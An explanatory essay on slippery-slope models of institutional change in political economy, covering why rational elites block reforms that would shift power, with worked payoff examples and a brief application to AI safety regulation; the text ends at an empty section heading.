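# Slippery-slope dynamics in models of institutional change, and what they imply for early AI safeguards

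## What a slippery slope means in political economy

Political economy is the study of how groups with different interests choose laws and institutions. In that field, a slippery slope is a sequence of reforms in which the first changes who has the power to make the rest. People who foresee the sequence may refuse the first reform, even if they would like it on its own. A small family of mathematical models, most from the late 1990s onward, describes when rational people do this.

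In the standard case, a ruler governs alone. Merchants invest little because they fear confiscation, so the country is poorer and he has little to tax. He would earn more under a limited constitution, with a parliament that protects property and leaves him a good share of the revenue. But he refuses it because a parliament would give the merchants a say in later constitutional changes, and he expects them to use it to bring in full democracy, under which he would earn much less than he does now. The country therefore keeps an arrangement that both the ruler and the merchants like less than the limited constitution, even though everyone involved understands the situation.

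A *state* is an institutional arrangement that fixes what each group receives and who may choose the next arrangement. The story has three states (absolute rule, limited constitution, full democracy). The *decision-maker* in a state is the group or coalition able to change the arrangement, which economists also call the "winning coalition" or the "effective median voter". Under absolute rule that is the ruler, and under the constitution it is the merchants. A group's *stage payoff* is what it receives in one period under a given state. Its *discount factor*, written β, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to this one. Later periods get weights of β², β³, and so on, so a ruler with a β near 0 takes the extra revenue and gives almost no weight to a democracy that is still some years off, and that weight rises with β.

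A state is *stable* if no decision-maker in it chooses to leave once society reaches it. The problem with the limited constitution in the story is that it is not stable. The *slide* is the set of further changes that follow a first reform because that reform shifted power. *Slippery-slope blocking* means rejecting a reform one would like if it were final, because of the slide one expects to follow.

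The merchants might promise to stop at the constitution, and even mean it, but once parliament sits they will have both the power and a reason to go further, and nobody will be able to hold them to their promise. This is the *commitment problem*, in which those who gain power from a reform cannot bind themselves not to use it for further change. A *commitment device* is any rule or arrangement that makes such a promise believable. One candidate is a *ceiling*, a legal limit on how far later rules may go, or on who may make them, for a stated time.

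### Would the actor accept it if it were final?

Many refusals look like blocking from the outside. Asking whether the actor would accept the reform if it were guaranteed to be the last usually shows which ones are. The ruler in the story would accept the reform with that guarantee, but he rejects it without one.

A factory owner who opposes a pollution tax because of the bill would still oppose it if he were guaranteed that no further reforms would follow. He objects to the reform's direct cost, as does a ruler who earns more under absolute rule than he would under any constitution. That ruler's regime persists because he has the power to change it and prefers it as it is. An observer who sees only his refusal can't tell him from a ruler who fears what the reform would lead to, but the difference matters to anyone trying to change their minds. A believable guarantee might win over the fearful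 ruler, but not the contented one, who needs compensation or pressure.

Refusal under uncertainty is harder to tell apart from a slippery slope, because there too a majority can reject a reform that would leave most people better off. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows this with an invented example of a country deciding whether to open to trade. In the example, 40 per cent of people work in industries that gain from the opening and 60 per cent in industries that lose. A third of the people in the losing industries will switch and gain too, so 60 per cent of the population gains 0.2 each and 40 per cent loses 0.2 each. But nobody in the losing industries knows who will be able to switch. Each of them has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing it, an average of about −0.067, so all 60 per cent vote no. They need not be risk-averse or confused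 to do so, and they vote no even though they know that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards. Fernandez and Rodrik had in mind South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's staunchest defender.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. Fernandez and Rodrik argued that this error is less likely to last than the rejection of a good reform, because people see how they fare under a bad reform and can repeal it, but learn nothing from a reform they reject. A later comment in the same journal, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), qualified this argument using Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model. Once a reform is in place, people move into the activities it favours and then vote to keep it, including some who would have rejected it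 had they known how they would fare. Voters who reject a trade opening because they don't know who will gain from it would still reject it if they were guaranteed that no other reform would ever follow. The ruler, by contrast, already knows exactly how he would fare under the constitution.

In logic textbooks, the slippery slope is the informal fallacy of claiming that one step will lead to disaster without saying how. In *Slippery Slope June*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh complains that some people invoke slippery slopes as if the phrase settled the matter, while others dismiss them just as flatly as fallacies. Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that a first step can make a second more likely without logically entailing it. They also cite the philosopher Douglas Walton, who sorted slope arguments into four types: those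 that rely on vague boundaries (the *sorites*), on precedent, or on causes, and a full version that combines the other three.

Slippery-slope models in political economy explain the slide by who will hold power after the first reform and what those people want. These premises can be wrong. A ruler who wrongly expects his merchants to push for further reform will block a harmless constitution, even though his reasoning is valid.

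### From clubs to constitutions

Economists came to the general problem by studying clubs. When a club votes on its membership, it also chooses its future voters, so a majority that wants to change the club's size once and then leave it alone may find that the new majority wants to change it again. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015), which first circulated in 1999, treats this problem formally. One of its building blocks puts the question about finality in mathematical form, as the size that the median member would choose if she could commit the club never to change it again.

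Roberts then showed that a club can stay indefinitely at a size its own median member dislikes. Suppose she would like the club to be one member smaller. In the smaller club, the new median voter would want to cut two more members and would have the votes to do it. Roberts's example, which again uses made-up payoffs, sets her loss in each period to the square of the distance between the club's actual size and her favourite. If nothing changes, she loses 1 in every period. If the club shrinks by one, she loses nothing for one period and then 4 in every period after that. Her total discounted loss is 1/(1 − β) in the first case and 4β/(1 − β) in the second, so she needs only a little patience, a β of at least ¼, to leave the club alone.

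Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998), in *Voting for voters*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2001, found similar behaviour in a society where one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate and nobody ever leaves. Members like some candidates ("friends") and dislike others ("enemies"), and newcomers vote in later rounds. Suppose a lone founder expects that once there are two members, every remaining candidate will be voted in. If he has more friends than enemies among the candidates, he admits his friends at once and accepts that his enemies will follow. Otherwise he admits nobody until the last round, then admits all his friends, because they no longer have a chance to vote in his enemies.

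*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) set out the general theory. It covers any setting in which today's decision determines who makes tomorrow's, and the example of the ruler and the three states is its simplest application. In this theory, an arrangement can be stable simply because the alternatives that enough people prefer to it are unstable. People will therefore often resist changes that would raise total welfare, because of the further changes they would set off.

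In a later essay, *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) call the wider phenomenon "strategic stability": institutions last because people block a first reform, fearing the less welcome changes that would follow. The essay stresses that most institutions are constantly changing, along paths shaped by past choices. Blocking of this kind is one of several reasons a particular institution might not change.

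### Slopes that run through power

Lawyers use the term much more broadly. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Whether to support A then depends on how much you like it, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. Most of the article is about that likelihood, and its running example is whether gun registration might lead to gun confiscation.

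Gun registration might lead to confiscation by several routes. It could change attitudes, if people came to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the government. It could be one of a series of steps, each too small for busy people to bother resisting. It could make confiscation easier to carry out, since the police would know which houses to search, and the register might also supply legal grounds for searches that American constitutional law would otherwise forbid. Precedent is another legal route, since a court that has upheld one restriction may extend its reasoning to the next. A victory on registration could give the gun-control movement momentum. Or registration could be enough of a nuisance that fewer people buy guns, which would shrink the bloc of voters who oppose confiscation. Volokh finds only the two routes that involve searches fairly plausible in this case.

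The shrinking bloc is the one that matches the economists' models, and Volokh illustrates it with hypothetical numbers. In his example, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half don't own guns and favour the ban by 75 to 25. The ban fails, with 52.5 per cent against. The legislature then passes a law that only makes buying a first handgun slow and expensive. Years later, gun owners have fallen to 40 per cent of voters. Opinion within each group hasn't changed, but total opposition to the ban has dropped to 47 per cent, so it can now pass.

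Laws can also shift power more directly, by changing who may vote, who moves into a district, or who may spend money on campaigns. They can create a constituency for their own expansion, too. A school programme that gives out $4,000 vouchers creates a group of parents who want larger ones, and a new enforcement agency employs people who tend to favour broadening the law they enforce.

In the attitude and precedent cases, people's opinions or legal doctrine change, and the same people may make both decisions. In the political-power case, the second decision passes to someone else, even if no one's opinions change. A far-sighted opponent can therefore predict the slide from what each group wants today, and the new decision-makers' promises are hard to believe. The models above cover only the political-power case, so they can't be used to support or refute a politician's fear that the public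 will simply get used to regulation.

Momentum is harder to classify. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, announced that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Volokh explains momentum by imperfect information. Legislators don't know how strong a movement really is, so they treat a win as evidence of strength and become less willing to oppose the movement. Perceived power changes first. In the basic models everyone already knows who can do what, so no one learns about a movement's strength from a win. In practice, perceived and actual power are harder to separate, because a movement that looks strong attracts activists and donors and may become strong as a result.

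Volokh writes that slippery slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters with single-peaked preferences, but this holds only while the electorate stays the same. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has one favourite policy and likes others less the further they lie from it. If the same people vote each time and B is unpopular today, it will be unpopular tomorrow whether or not A passes. If the electorate changes, the majority can flip without anyone changing their mind, as in Volokh's own handgun example. This explains the apparent contradiction between Volokh and the economists, since Roberts's club members are fully rational and still face a slope.

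Like the economists, Volokh thinks fear of a slippery slope can block beneficial changes. In what he calls the "slippery slope inefficiency", a beneficial policy A fails because swing voters fear it will lead to B. He thinks constitutional guarantees could sometimes prevent this. He also warns that blocking A is risky, because a public that wants something done may lose patience and demand B outright.

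None of these models is about artificial intelligence, and applying them to it is an inference. They raise the question of whether AI companies and their political allies might reject a modest safeguard they could accept, such as a duty to publish safety tests, because it would empower people who want much stricter rules. Running and publishing the tests would be a direct cost. If the same bill created an office with authority to write further rules, that part of the bill would be a *power-shifting provision*, meaning a part of a law that changes who can make or influence later rules. A company would be in the ruler's position if it fought the bill because of the office but would accept the same duty to publish if it were sure that no further rules would follow.

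## The basic model: why rulers reject a reform they would like

Acemoglu and colleagues call the example of the ruler and the merchants "Inefficient Inertia". In their version, the ruler is an elite (E), the merchants are a middle class (M), and the three states are absolutist monarchy (a), constitutional monarchy (c) and democracy (d). They rank the payoffs as in the story but give no figures, so the numbers in the table are invented.

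| State | Who decides what comes next | Elite's stage payoff | Middle class's stage payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist monarchy (a) | Elite | 6 | 1 |
| Constitutional monarchy (c) | Middle class | 8 | 4 |
| Democracy (d) | Middle class | 2 | 7 |

### The elite's calculation

The middle class decides in d and stays there, because d is the state it likes best. In c it receives 4 a period and could have 7 in d, so it moves to d in the next period, and a constitution lasts only one period. In a, the elite is therefore choosing between 6 in every period, and 8 once followed by 2 in every later period.

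Write w(a), w(c) and w(d) for the elite's stage payoffs. Since 1 + β + β² + … adds up to 1/(1 − β), the elite's two options have these values:

- refusing: w(a)/(1 − β)
- reforming: w(c) + βw(d)/(1 − β)

Multiplying both by (1 − β) turns them into averages per period. The elite reforms if (1 − β)w(c) + βw(d) is greater than w(a), which rearranges to

β < (w(c) − w(a)) / (w(c) − w(d)) = (8 − 6)/(8 − 2) = 1/3.

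An elite with a β of 0.5 gives each period half the weight of the one before. Reform is worth 8 + 2 = 10 in total and refusal is worth 12, so the elite refuses. The weighted averages per period are 5 for reform and 6 for refusal.

The numerator is what the elite gains from the constitution while it lasts, and the denominator is what the elite loses when democracy replaces it. If democracy were worth 5 to the elite instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 2/3. If it were worth 6 or more, the elite would accept the reform at any β, because democracy would leave it no worse off than it is now.

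A β below 1/3 need not mean extreme impatience, because β discounts a whole period, which here is the time the middle class needs to turn a constitution into a democracy. Suppose the elite gives each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before. If it expects democracy ten years after the reform, β is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and it refuses. It would accept only if it expected democracy to take at least 22 years, which would lower β to about 0.32.

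An elite whose patience is below the threshold also foresees democracy but reforms anyway. The country then passes through c and ends in d, the only stable state. If the elite's patience is above the threshold, a is stable too, so greater patience raises the number of stable states from one to two.

The refusal leaves both players worse off. They receive 6 and 1 under absolutism, and would receive 8 and 4 under the constitution. Absolutism is therefore *Pareto-inefficient*, which means that some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The middle class is hurt by a power it doesn't yet have, the ability to go on to democracy. If it could give up that power in advance, it would get 4 in every period instead of 1.

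### Three axioms

The general theory covers any finite number of people and states. For each state, Acemoglu and colleagues specify everyone's stage payoff and the winning coalitions, which are those with enough power to change the state. They assume that adding people to a winning coalition can't make it lose, and that two coalitions with no members in common can't both win in the same state. Dictatorship, majority rule, weighted voting and supermajority rule all satisfy these assumptions.

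Let φ(x) be the state in which society settles if it starts in x, so that x is stable when φ(x) = x. Write y ≻ₓ x when everyone in some winning coalition in x has a higher stage payoff in y than in x. With a single decision-maker, this means that the decision-maker in x has a higher stage payoff in y. The subscript is needed because different people decide in different states. In the example, c ≻ₐ a holds because the elite decides in a and its stage payoff is 8 in c and 6 in a. The relation compares only stage payoffs and leaves out what happens next, so it holds even though a patient elite will refuse to move to c.

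Acemoglu and colleagues put three axioms on φ:

1. *Desirability.* If φ(x) = y and y is a different state from x, then y ≻ₓ x. People with the power to leave a state leave it only if they prefer the place where society will settle.
2. *Stability.* If φ(x) = y, then φ(y) = y. Society settles only in a state that its decision-makers will not leave.
3. *Rationality.* If z is stable, z ≻ₓ x and z ≻ₓ y, then φ(x) is not y. Society doesn't settle in y if the decision-makers in x could instead have had a stable state that they prefer both to y and to where they started.

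In the example, these conditions determine where society ends up from each starting state. The middle class likes no state better than d, so φ(d) = d by desirability. From c, desirability rules out going back to a, and rationality rules out staying in c, because d is stable and the middle class prefers it. So φ(c) = d. From a, society can't settle in c, because c is not stable, or in d, because the elite prefers a to d, so φ(a) = a.

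The axioms don't include a discount factor because they apply to people patient enough to care almost entirely about where society ends up. They give the wrong answer for an elite with a β of 0.2, which would take the payoff of 8 even though democracy follows.

### Finding the stable states

With three states, elimination is quick. With thirty it would be hopeless, and one might also wonder whether any φ satisfies all three axioms. Theorem 1 establishes that at least one does, provided that preferences contain no cycles, and it gives a recursive way to find it:

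1. List the states in such an order that the decision-makers in each state prefer none of the states further down the list.
2. Mark the first state on the list as stable.
3. Take the next state, x. Look at the states above it and pick out those that already have the "stable" mark and that the decision-makers in x prefer to x.
4. If there are none, mark x as stable. If there are some, society goes from x to the one that the decision-makers like best. (Where a coalition decides, this means one that no winning coalition in x would swap for another on the shortlist.)
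5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list runs out.

In the example, the procedure takes the states in the order d, c, a. It marks d as stable. For c, the only earlier state is d, which is stable and which the middle class prefers, so society moves from c to d. For a, the earlier states are d and c. The elite dislikes d, and c is not marked as stable, so the shortlist is empty and a is stable.

Step 3 creates the slippery-slope effect by removing the constitution from the elite's shortlist before considering the elite's payoff from it. Raising that payoff in c from 8 to 80 would therefore leave φ(a) = a unchanged, but the elite would have to be more patient to reject the constitution. The threshold for β would rise from 1/3 to 74/78, or about 0.95, so a very attractive first reform will still get through unless the people in power are very patient.

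Sometimes two stable states remain on the shortlist and no winning coalition prefers either one to the other. Suppose two people must both agree to any change, and both would gain from moving to y or z, but one prefers y and the other prefers z. The axioms allow either move. Theorem 1 also shows that such ties can affect which stable state society reaches, but not which states are stable.

### Adding votes and proposals

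Theorem 1 uses axioms to restrict where society may end up, without modelling any voting. This leaves open whether self-interested people would get there by making proposals and casting ballots. To answer this, Acemoglu and colleagues study the Markov perfect equilibria of a game with infinitely many periods. In each period, people can propose moving to another state, and the move happens if a winning coalition votes for it. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each person's plan is a best response to everyone else's from any point onwards, and depends on the current state but not on how society got there.

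Theorem 2 connects the two approaches. If people are patient enough, society ends up in the state given by some φ that satisfies the axioms, whatever the rules about who proposes and in what order people vote. Conversely, for every such φ there are some rules of procedure that lead to it. How patient people must be depends on the payoffs; in the three-state example, any β above 1/3 is enough.

So the voting procedure hardly matters. It can break a tie of the kind just described, since whoever proposes first may get her favourite of y and z. Where there is only one φ, changing the agenda doesn't change the outcome. An elite that fears democracy would need to change who holds a winning coalition, because letting its own members propose first in parliament wouldn't protect it.

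The theorem also requires that everyone bear a small loss whenever the state changes. Acemoglu and colleagues use this loss to rule out endless cycling and to prove that an equilibrium exists in which nobody chooses at random.

The Markov restriction does no harm in this example, although it looks more suspicious. In many repeated games, people keep their promises because others would punish them for breaking them, and the restriction rules out such punishment by requiring plans to ignore history. Here, the elite makes no more decisions once it has given up power, so it could not punish the middle class even if plans could depend on history.

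### Why a disliked state can last

In the example, the only player with any power in state a would rather be in c, but a survives because c would not last. The natural explanation for why an arrangement survives, that nobody strong enough wants to replace it, therefore fails here.

More generally, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, understanding why an institution persists requires studying what would happen after it changed. The facts that explain the refusal, such as the merchants' later ambitions, concern a state that society never reaches. A historian who looks only at the politics of the absolutist court may find nobody there who opposes a constitution for its own sake.

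The same structure appears outside constitutional politics. In a war, one side may refuse a concession that would leave both sides better off because it would shift the balance of power against them. A company's directors may turn down a chief executive who would raise the value of the firm if they expect that executive to become powerful enough to cut their privileges. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Robinson (1997) and by Bourguignon and Verdier (2000) on why a dictator or an oligarchy might be reluctant to provide education or productive public goods for fear of losing power.

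The blocking described as "inefficient inertia" is pure waste in the three-state example, but blocking can also protect people. In a hypothetical example, three politicians with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 share the spoils of office in proportion to their strength. Any group with more than half the total strength of the remaining politicians can expel the others. Any two could expel the third and each get a larger share, but the stronger of the two would then have more than half the remaining strength and could expel the weaker. The weaker member of every possible pair foresees this and refuses, so all three stay. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that politicians form coalitions only just large enough to win. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in their theory such a coalition will typically not form, because it is generally unstable.

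The same kind of protection appears in work on voting rules. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studied groups that use their current voting rule to decide whether to replace it. The motivating case is decentralised autonomous organisations, which their members govern by votes recorded on a blockchain. Voters in the basic model don't look ahead. They compare rules only by how often each would put them on the winning side.

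With three voters and coin-toss opinions, simple majority rule puts each of them on the winning side three-quarters of the time. If instead every motion needed the support of both the first and the second voter, those two would still win three-quarters of the time, while the third would drop to half. The first two therefore lose nothing by voting away the third one's say. In a version of the model where voters expect opinions to be coin tosses and may vote for change when they are indifferent, Gafni proved that the only rule that can't be voted out is dictatorship. (The proof covers rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and unanimous groups get their way.)

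Gafni then considered voters who do look ahead. If they believed that every change would eventually end in dictatorship, they might avoid making any change at all. A rule could then last because every coalition that would gain from replacing it expects a further, worse replacement. Fear of a slide can therefore preserve a shared system of government, although in the elite's case it prevents one from being adopted. Which effect occurs depends on where society starts and where the slide would end.

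### Longer chains

The ruler's country has only two steps ahead of it. A longer chain gives a stranger result, derived from Theorem 1 using additional invented payoffs.

Suppose that democracy gives power to a third group, the workers, instead of the middle class. The workers would want to move to a fourth state, e, with heavy taxes on property, where they would keep power. In e the elite receives 1 and the middle class 2. The middle class still prefers d, where it receives 7, to c, where it receives 4, but it prefers c to e.

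The procedure now runs in the order e, d, c, a, and e is stable. The workers would move from d to e, so d is not stable. In c, the middle class would like d, but moving there would lead to e, which it does not want, so c is stable. The elite prefers c to a, so it moves from a to c, and society stays there. Adding e makes the constitution safe for the elite because the middle class fears e, even though the elite would do even worse in e than in d.

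This works only if the middle class is patient enough to stop at c. Moving on would give it 7 once and then 2 in every later period, while staying gives it 4 in every period. Putting these payoffs into the formula for the elite's threshold shows that the middle class stays if its β is above (7 − 4)/(7 − 2) = 3/5. If everyone has a β of 0.7, the middle class stays in c and the elite reforms. If everyone has a β of 0.5, the middle class moves on to democracy. The elite then expects 8, then 2, then 1 in every later period, an average of 4.75, so it refuses to reform because staying in a gives it 6. If everyone has a β of 0.2, the elite reforms even though the middle class will move on, because it hardly cares about the later losses. More patience therefore doesn't always lead to more blocking. As β rises in this chain, the elite goes from reforming to refusing, and then back to reforming once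 the middle class is patient enough to stay in c.

Take a chain of states in which each decision-maker prefers the next state to the current one, but prefers the current one to every other state. The last state is stable. The one before it is not, because its decision-maker wants the last state and can keep it. The state two from the end is stable, because its decision-maker would like the next state but moving there would lead to the last one, which they like less than the current state. Working backward in the same way, stable and unstable states alternate to the start of the chain.

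| States in the chain | Stable states | What a patient elite does in a |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | c | Reforms |
| a, c, d | a, d | Refuses |
| a, c, d, e | c, e | Reforms, and society stays in c |
| a, c, d, e, f | a, d, f | Refuses |

The alternation between stable and unstable states depends on decision-makers preferring only the next state to their own. If they preferred the next two states to their own and considered all later states worse, every third state would be stable, again counting back from the end. When preferences vary along the chain, no simple rule identifies the stable states, so one has to run the procedure.

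The odd-or-even rule is unreliable as a forecast because nobody knows how many rounds of constitutional change lie ahead. Two rulers with identical payoffs would make opposite choices if one thought the chain had a fifth state and the other didn't. The reasoning about the step right after the first reform is more robust. A first reform is safe when the people who gain power from it have their own reasons to stop. An elite could look for such reasons directly, for instance by asking whether the merchants are afraid of the workers, without working out the whole chain.

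### Assumptions behind the result

The procedure has no starting point if preferences form a cycle. The standard example has three equal voters. From best to worst, the first ranks the options x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. A majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, so for every option there is another that a majority prefers. A cycle can also arise between states with different decision-makers, if a king would like to hand power to a parliament and the parliament would like to hand it back. Theorems 1 and 2 assume that neither kind of cycle occurs, and Theorem 3 gives conditions under which neither can.

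The players also know all the payoffs, including those in states that no one has tried. In the example, the elite is certain that the middle class will go on to democracy. Suppose instead that the elite thinks this will happen in the next period with probability p, and otherwise never. An average period after the reform is then worth 8 − 6βp, so the elite reforms if βp is below 1/3. An elite with a β close to 1 would refuse if it put the chance of a slide at more than about one in three, so it can reject the reform even if it thinks a slide is unlikely. This calculation extends the example, using the same invented payoffs, and shows that the decision can depend on a belief that nobody can check before the reform.

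Other kinds of ignorance can stop a good reform even where there is no slippery slope, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's trade example. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), one party proposes a policy and the other must accept or reject it, often without being able to tell what it contains. A legislature may reject an executive's proposal that would benefit them both, because it can't tell the proposal from a power grab. In one of the paper's examples, the parties fail to agree more than half the time. The party that can't check the policy would accept one drawn at random from the same set, because it distrusts the proposer's choice. The elite in the three-state example already likes what the constitution contains, so neither a random draw nor full disclosure would help it.

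The last assumption is that nobody can make a binding promise about later changes or payments. With a β of 0.5, the elite is 2 worse off in total if it reforms. The middle class would gain 9, since it would get 4 and then 7 in every later period instead of 1 in every period. If it paid the elite 3 before the reform, both would be better off. The elite couldn't rely on a promise to pay after the reform, because by then the middle class would have no reason to keep it. The example therefore also assumes that the middle class can't pay in advance, which is plausible when it is poor and the elite can confiscate what it has.

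Acemoglu and colleagues mostly leave out payments between people, although their framework can handle a limited number of them by adding states with the same decision-makers but different payoffs. They contrast their results with those of Gomes and Jehiel (2005), who studied a similar setting with payments and found that inefficient outcomes can arise when people are impatient. Without payments, inefficient outcomes are more likely when people are patient, because a patient elite gives more weight to what would follow the reform.

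## When blocking breaks down in the models

In the three-state example, a patient elite refuses a constitution that it would like. The example assumes that the elite has only three arrangements to choose from, that it can keep absolutism without effort or loss, and that its members expect to belong to it forever. Economists have changed each of these assumptions, and in the resulting models the elite often no longer refuses.

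### Stable from one side

In Roberts's example, a patient median member puts up with a club one member too large because a smaller one would go on shrinking. Say that the club has 13 members. If it shrank to 12, her favourite size, it would go on to 10 and stay there. Growth is no better for her, since a club of 14 would grow to 15 and stay there. (The sizes are invented, but the gaps between them are Roberts's.)

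Roberts calls a club size of 13 an *intrinsic* steady state, since it lasts only because of what would happen after the club left it. A size of 10 is *extrinsic*, since the median member of a club of 10 likes that size best and it would last whatever people expected to happen at other sizes. In the three-state example, absolutism is intrinsic and democracy is extrinsic. Intrinsic steady states disappear if members are impatient enough, just as the elite accepts the constitution when its β is below 1/3.

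Roberts thought intrinsic steady states were likely to be common. In a club that shares the cost of a public good, each new member lowers everyone's bill and barely changes what the club provides, so the median member always wants the club to grow. If such a club stops growing before it has admitted everyone, only fear of what the next vote would decide can be holding it back. Trade unions and partnerships can have the opposite problem, because each member wants the smallest club that still includes her. The median member could vote to expel everyone junior to her, but she would then be the most junior member left, and the next majority would expel her.

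An unexpected shock can permanently move a club off one of these resting points. Take a cost-sharing club that has stopped at 20 members although its median member would like 25. If two members leave by accident, the remaining 18 vote to go back up to 20, but if one joins by accident, the club never returns to 20, because the median member of a club of 21 also wants it to be larger. Roberts also considered an unexpected shock that ends the club's reason for staying at 20 while its median member still wants more members. The club then grows, whatever form the shock took. He therefore thought that unexpected shocks would eliminate intrinsic steady states over time.

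By the same reasoning, if bankruptcy forces a king to accept a constitution, he will not get absolutism back. Once the merchants hold power, they move on to democracy. Refusing a constitution may have been rational every year until then, but it protected him only until the first such accident.

This argument applies only to unforeseen shocks. A king who expects to go bankrupt in ten years will take that into account today, and Roberts left that case open.

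### Steps too small to fear

In Roberts's model, the median member can only remove whole members, which limits how small a change can be. Gieczewski (2020), in *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, studied organisations that can make arbitrarily small policy changes and found that fear of a slippery slope does not permanently stop them from changing policy.

His main setting is an organisation that people can join and leave freely, such as a town. Residents vote on policy, and policy affects who lives there. In his example, a local tax rate of 20 per cent attracts residents whose median voter wants 18 per cent. A rate of 18 per cent would attract residents whose median voter wants 16, at 16 the new median voter would want 15, and so on down to perhaps 10 per cent, where the median voter is content. The first median voter may well prefer a permanent rate of 20 per cent to one of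 10, so she seems to have the same reason to refuse a cut as the ruler has to refuse a constitution.

But she can cut the rate by a tiny amount, ε. This moves policy towards her favourite, so she gains something roughly proportional to ε. She also hands control to a new median voter, whose tastes differ only slightly from hers and who will therefore choose almost what she would have chosen. Her loss is the product of two small quantities, the difference in tastes and the resulting change in the path of policy. When ε is small enough, the loss is smaller than the gain, so she makes the cut.

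The same argument applies at 19.9 per cent and at every later rate that the median voter of the day would like to lower. The only policies that last are *myopically stable*, which means that the person in charge would leave them alone even if she gave no thought to what came next. (With free entry, Gieczewski proved this for all equilibria near a stable policy, and further away for a class of equilibria with a simple structure.)

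A town of patient voters still slides down the slope, but slowly. Gieczewski derived the speed for voters whose losses grow with the square of the distance from their favourite policy. Suppose that each median voter's favourite lies 30 per cent of the way from the current policy to the end point, and that the town votes often. By his formula, covering half the remaining distance then takes (4/3) × ln 2 / r years, where r is the yearly discount rate. That is about 18 years at a rate of 5 per cent and about 37 years at 2.5 per cent. Voters who ignored the future would cover the same distance in two votes.

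In this limit, the slide leaves each median voter no better off than freezing the policy where she found it. She gains from a step because it holds for one period before someone else takes over, so her gain shrinks to zero as the periods get shorter. Someone who watched such a town for five years might easily conclude that its voters were blocking change.

The slide can also end somewhere that most people don't like. In another of Gieczewski's examples, 60 per cent of the population are moderates, but extremists are more willing to join a moderate organisation than moderates are to join an extreme one. The organisation ends up with an extreme policy and a membership drawn from 28 per cent of the population, all of them extremists.

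Gieczewski obtained the same result without free entry, in a model where a ruling coalition decides whom to admit to power and policy affects everyone, whether or not they belong to the coalition. That is very close to the setting in which Roberts, and Acemoglu and colleagues, found blocking. The results differ because of the size of the smallest possible step. Sufficiently patient people can block change forever if the list of possible arrangements is fixed and finite, but at any given level of patience, blocking fails once the arrangements are close enough together. If the steps shrink while people become more patient, the result depends on which happens faster.

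Gieczewski illustrates this with the right to vote. Suppose voting depends on income, and whoever decides always wants to extend the vote to people slightly poorer than the poorest current voters. If the law can set the income threshold anywhere, the country reaches full democracy through a series of small extensions. If it can extend the vote only to broad categories, such as landowners, taxpayers or men who can read, the process is likely to stall.

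The argument requires both small steps in policy and that each new decision-maker resemble the last. The ruler in the three-state example could not save himself by offering a tenth of a constitution if that tenth gave the merchants full control over the next change. He would need a series of intermediate groups, each slightly closer to the merchants than the one before, and many countries have no such groups.

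### When refusal is dangerous

The examples so far assume that people who refuse a reform keep what they have. Suppose instead that each year of absolutism carries a probability p of a crisis, such as a revolution, that leaves the elite with a payoff of 0 in every later year. The other payoffs are the invented ones from the three-state example. A period is now a year, the elite's β is 0.9, and democracy always follows one year after the constitution.

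Reform gives the elite 8 once and then 2 in every later year:

8 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 8 + 18 = 26.

Let V be the value of refusing. The elite gets 6 this year. With probability 1 − p it faces the same choice next year, and otherwise it gets nothing more. So

V = 6 + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives V = 6/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Without any risk, V is 60 and the elite refuses. It reforms once V drops below 26, which happens when

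0.1 + 0.9p > 6/26, or p > 0.145.

When the yearly risk is above about 14.5 per cent, the elite accepts a constitution that it knows will end in democracy. It still dislikes democracy just as much, but refusing the constitution would now leave it worse off than accepting.

The same calculation for other values of β gives these thresholds:

| Elite's β | Yearly crisis risk above which it reforms |
|---|---|
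| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 14.5% |
| 0.95 | 8.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.9% |

With these payoffs, the threshold never rises above 25 per cent, so any larger risk makes the elite reform, however patient it is. Patience was the reason the elite refused reform when there was no crisis, but here a very patient elite reforms even when the risk is quite small, because a small risk that recurs every year is almost certain to ruin it in the long run.

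These figures depend heavily on what the elite believes about the crisis. If the elite expects a crisis to leave it with 2 a year, the same as democracy, the threshold at a β of 0.9 rises from 14.5 to 63 per cent. The threshold is also 63 per cent if the elite expects a crisis to leave it with nothing and the yearly risk to stay the same after the reform. To persuade such an elite, a reformer would have to show that the danger is severe and that the constitution would reduce it, as well as that the danger exists.

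Real elites can also try to buy off the people who threaten them, an option the calculation leaves out. Acemoglu and Robinson studied it in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor can revolt only in the occasional periods when they are well organised. In such a period, the elite can pay them and promise more money later, but the poor know that the payments will stop once they are no longer a threat. If they are rarely organised, one round of payments is too little to satisfy them. The elite then extends the vote to the poor, who can use it to keep taxing the rich after the danger of revolt has passed.

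If the poor are organised often, the elite will have to pay them often anyway, so its promise to pay is believable enough for it to keep its monopoly on power. A more frequent threat therefore makes reform less likely in this model, but more likely in the calculation above, where the elite can't pay. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite also reforms in order to shift power, since nothing weaker would convince the poor, whereas the ruler fears a constitution because it would shift power.

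### A third group that might seize power

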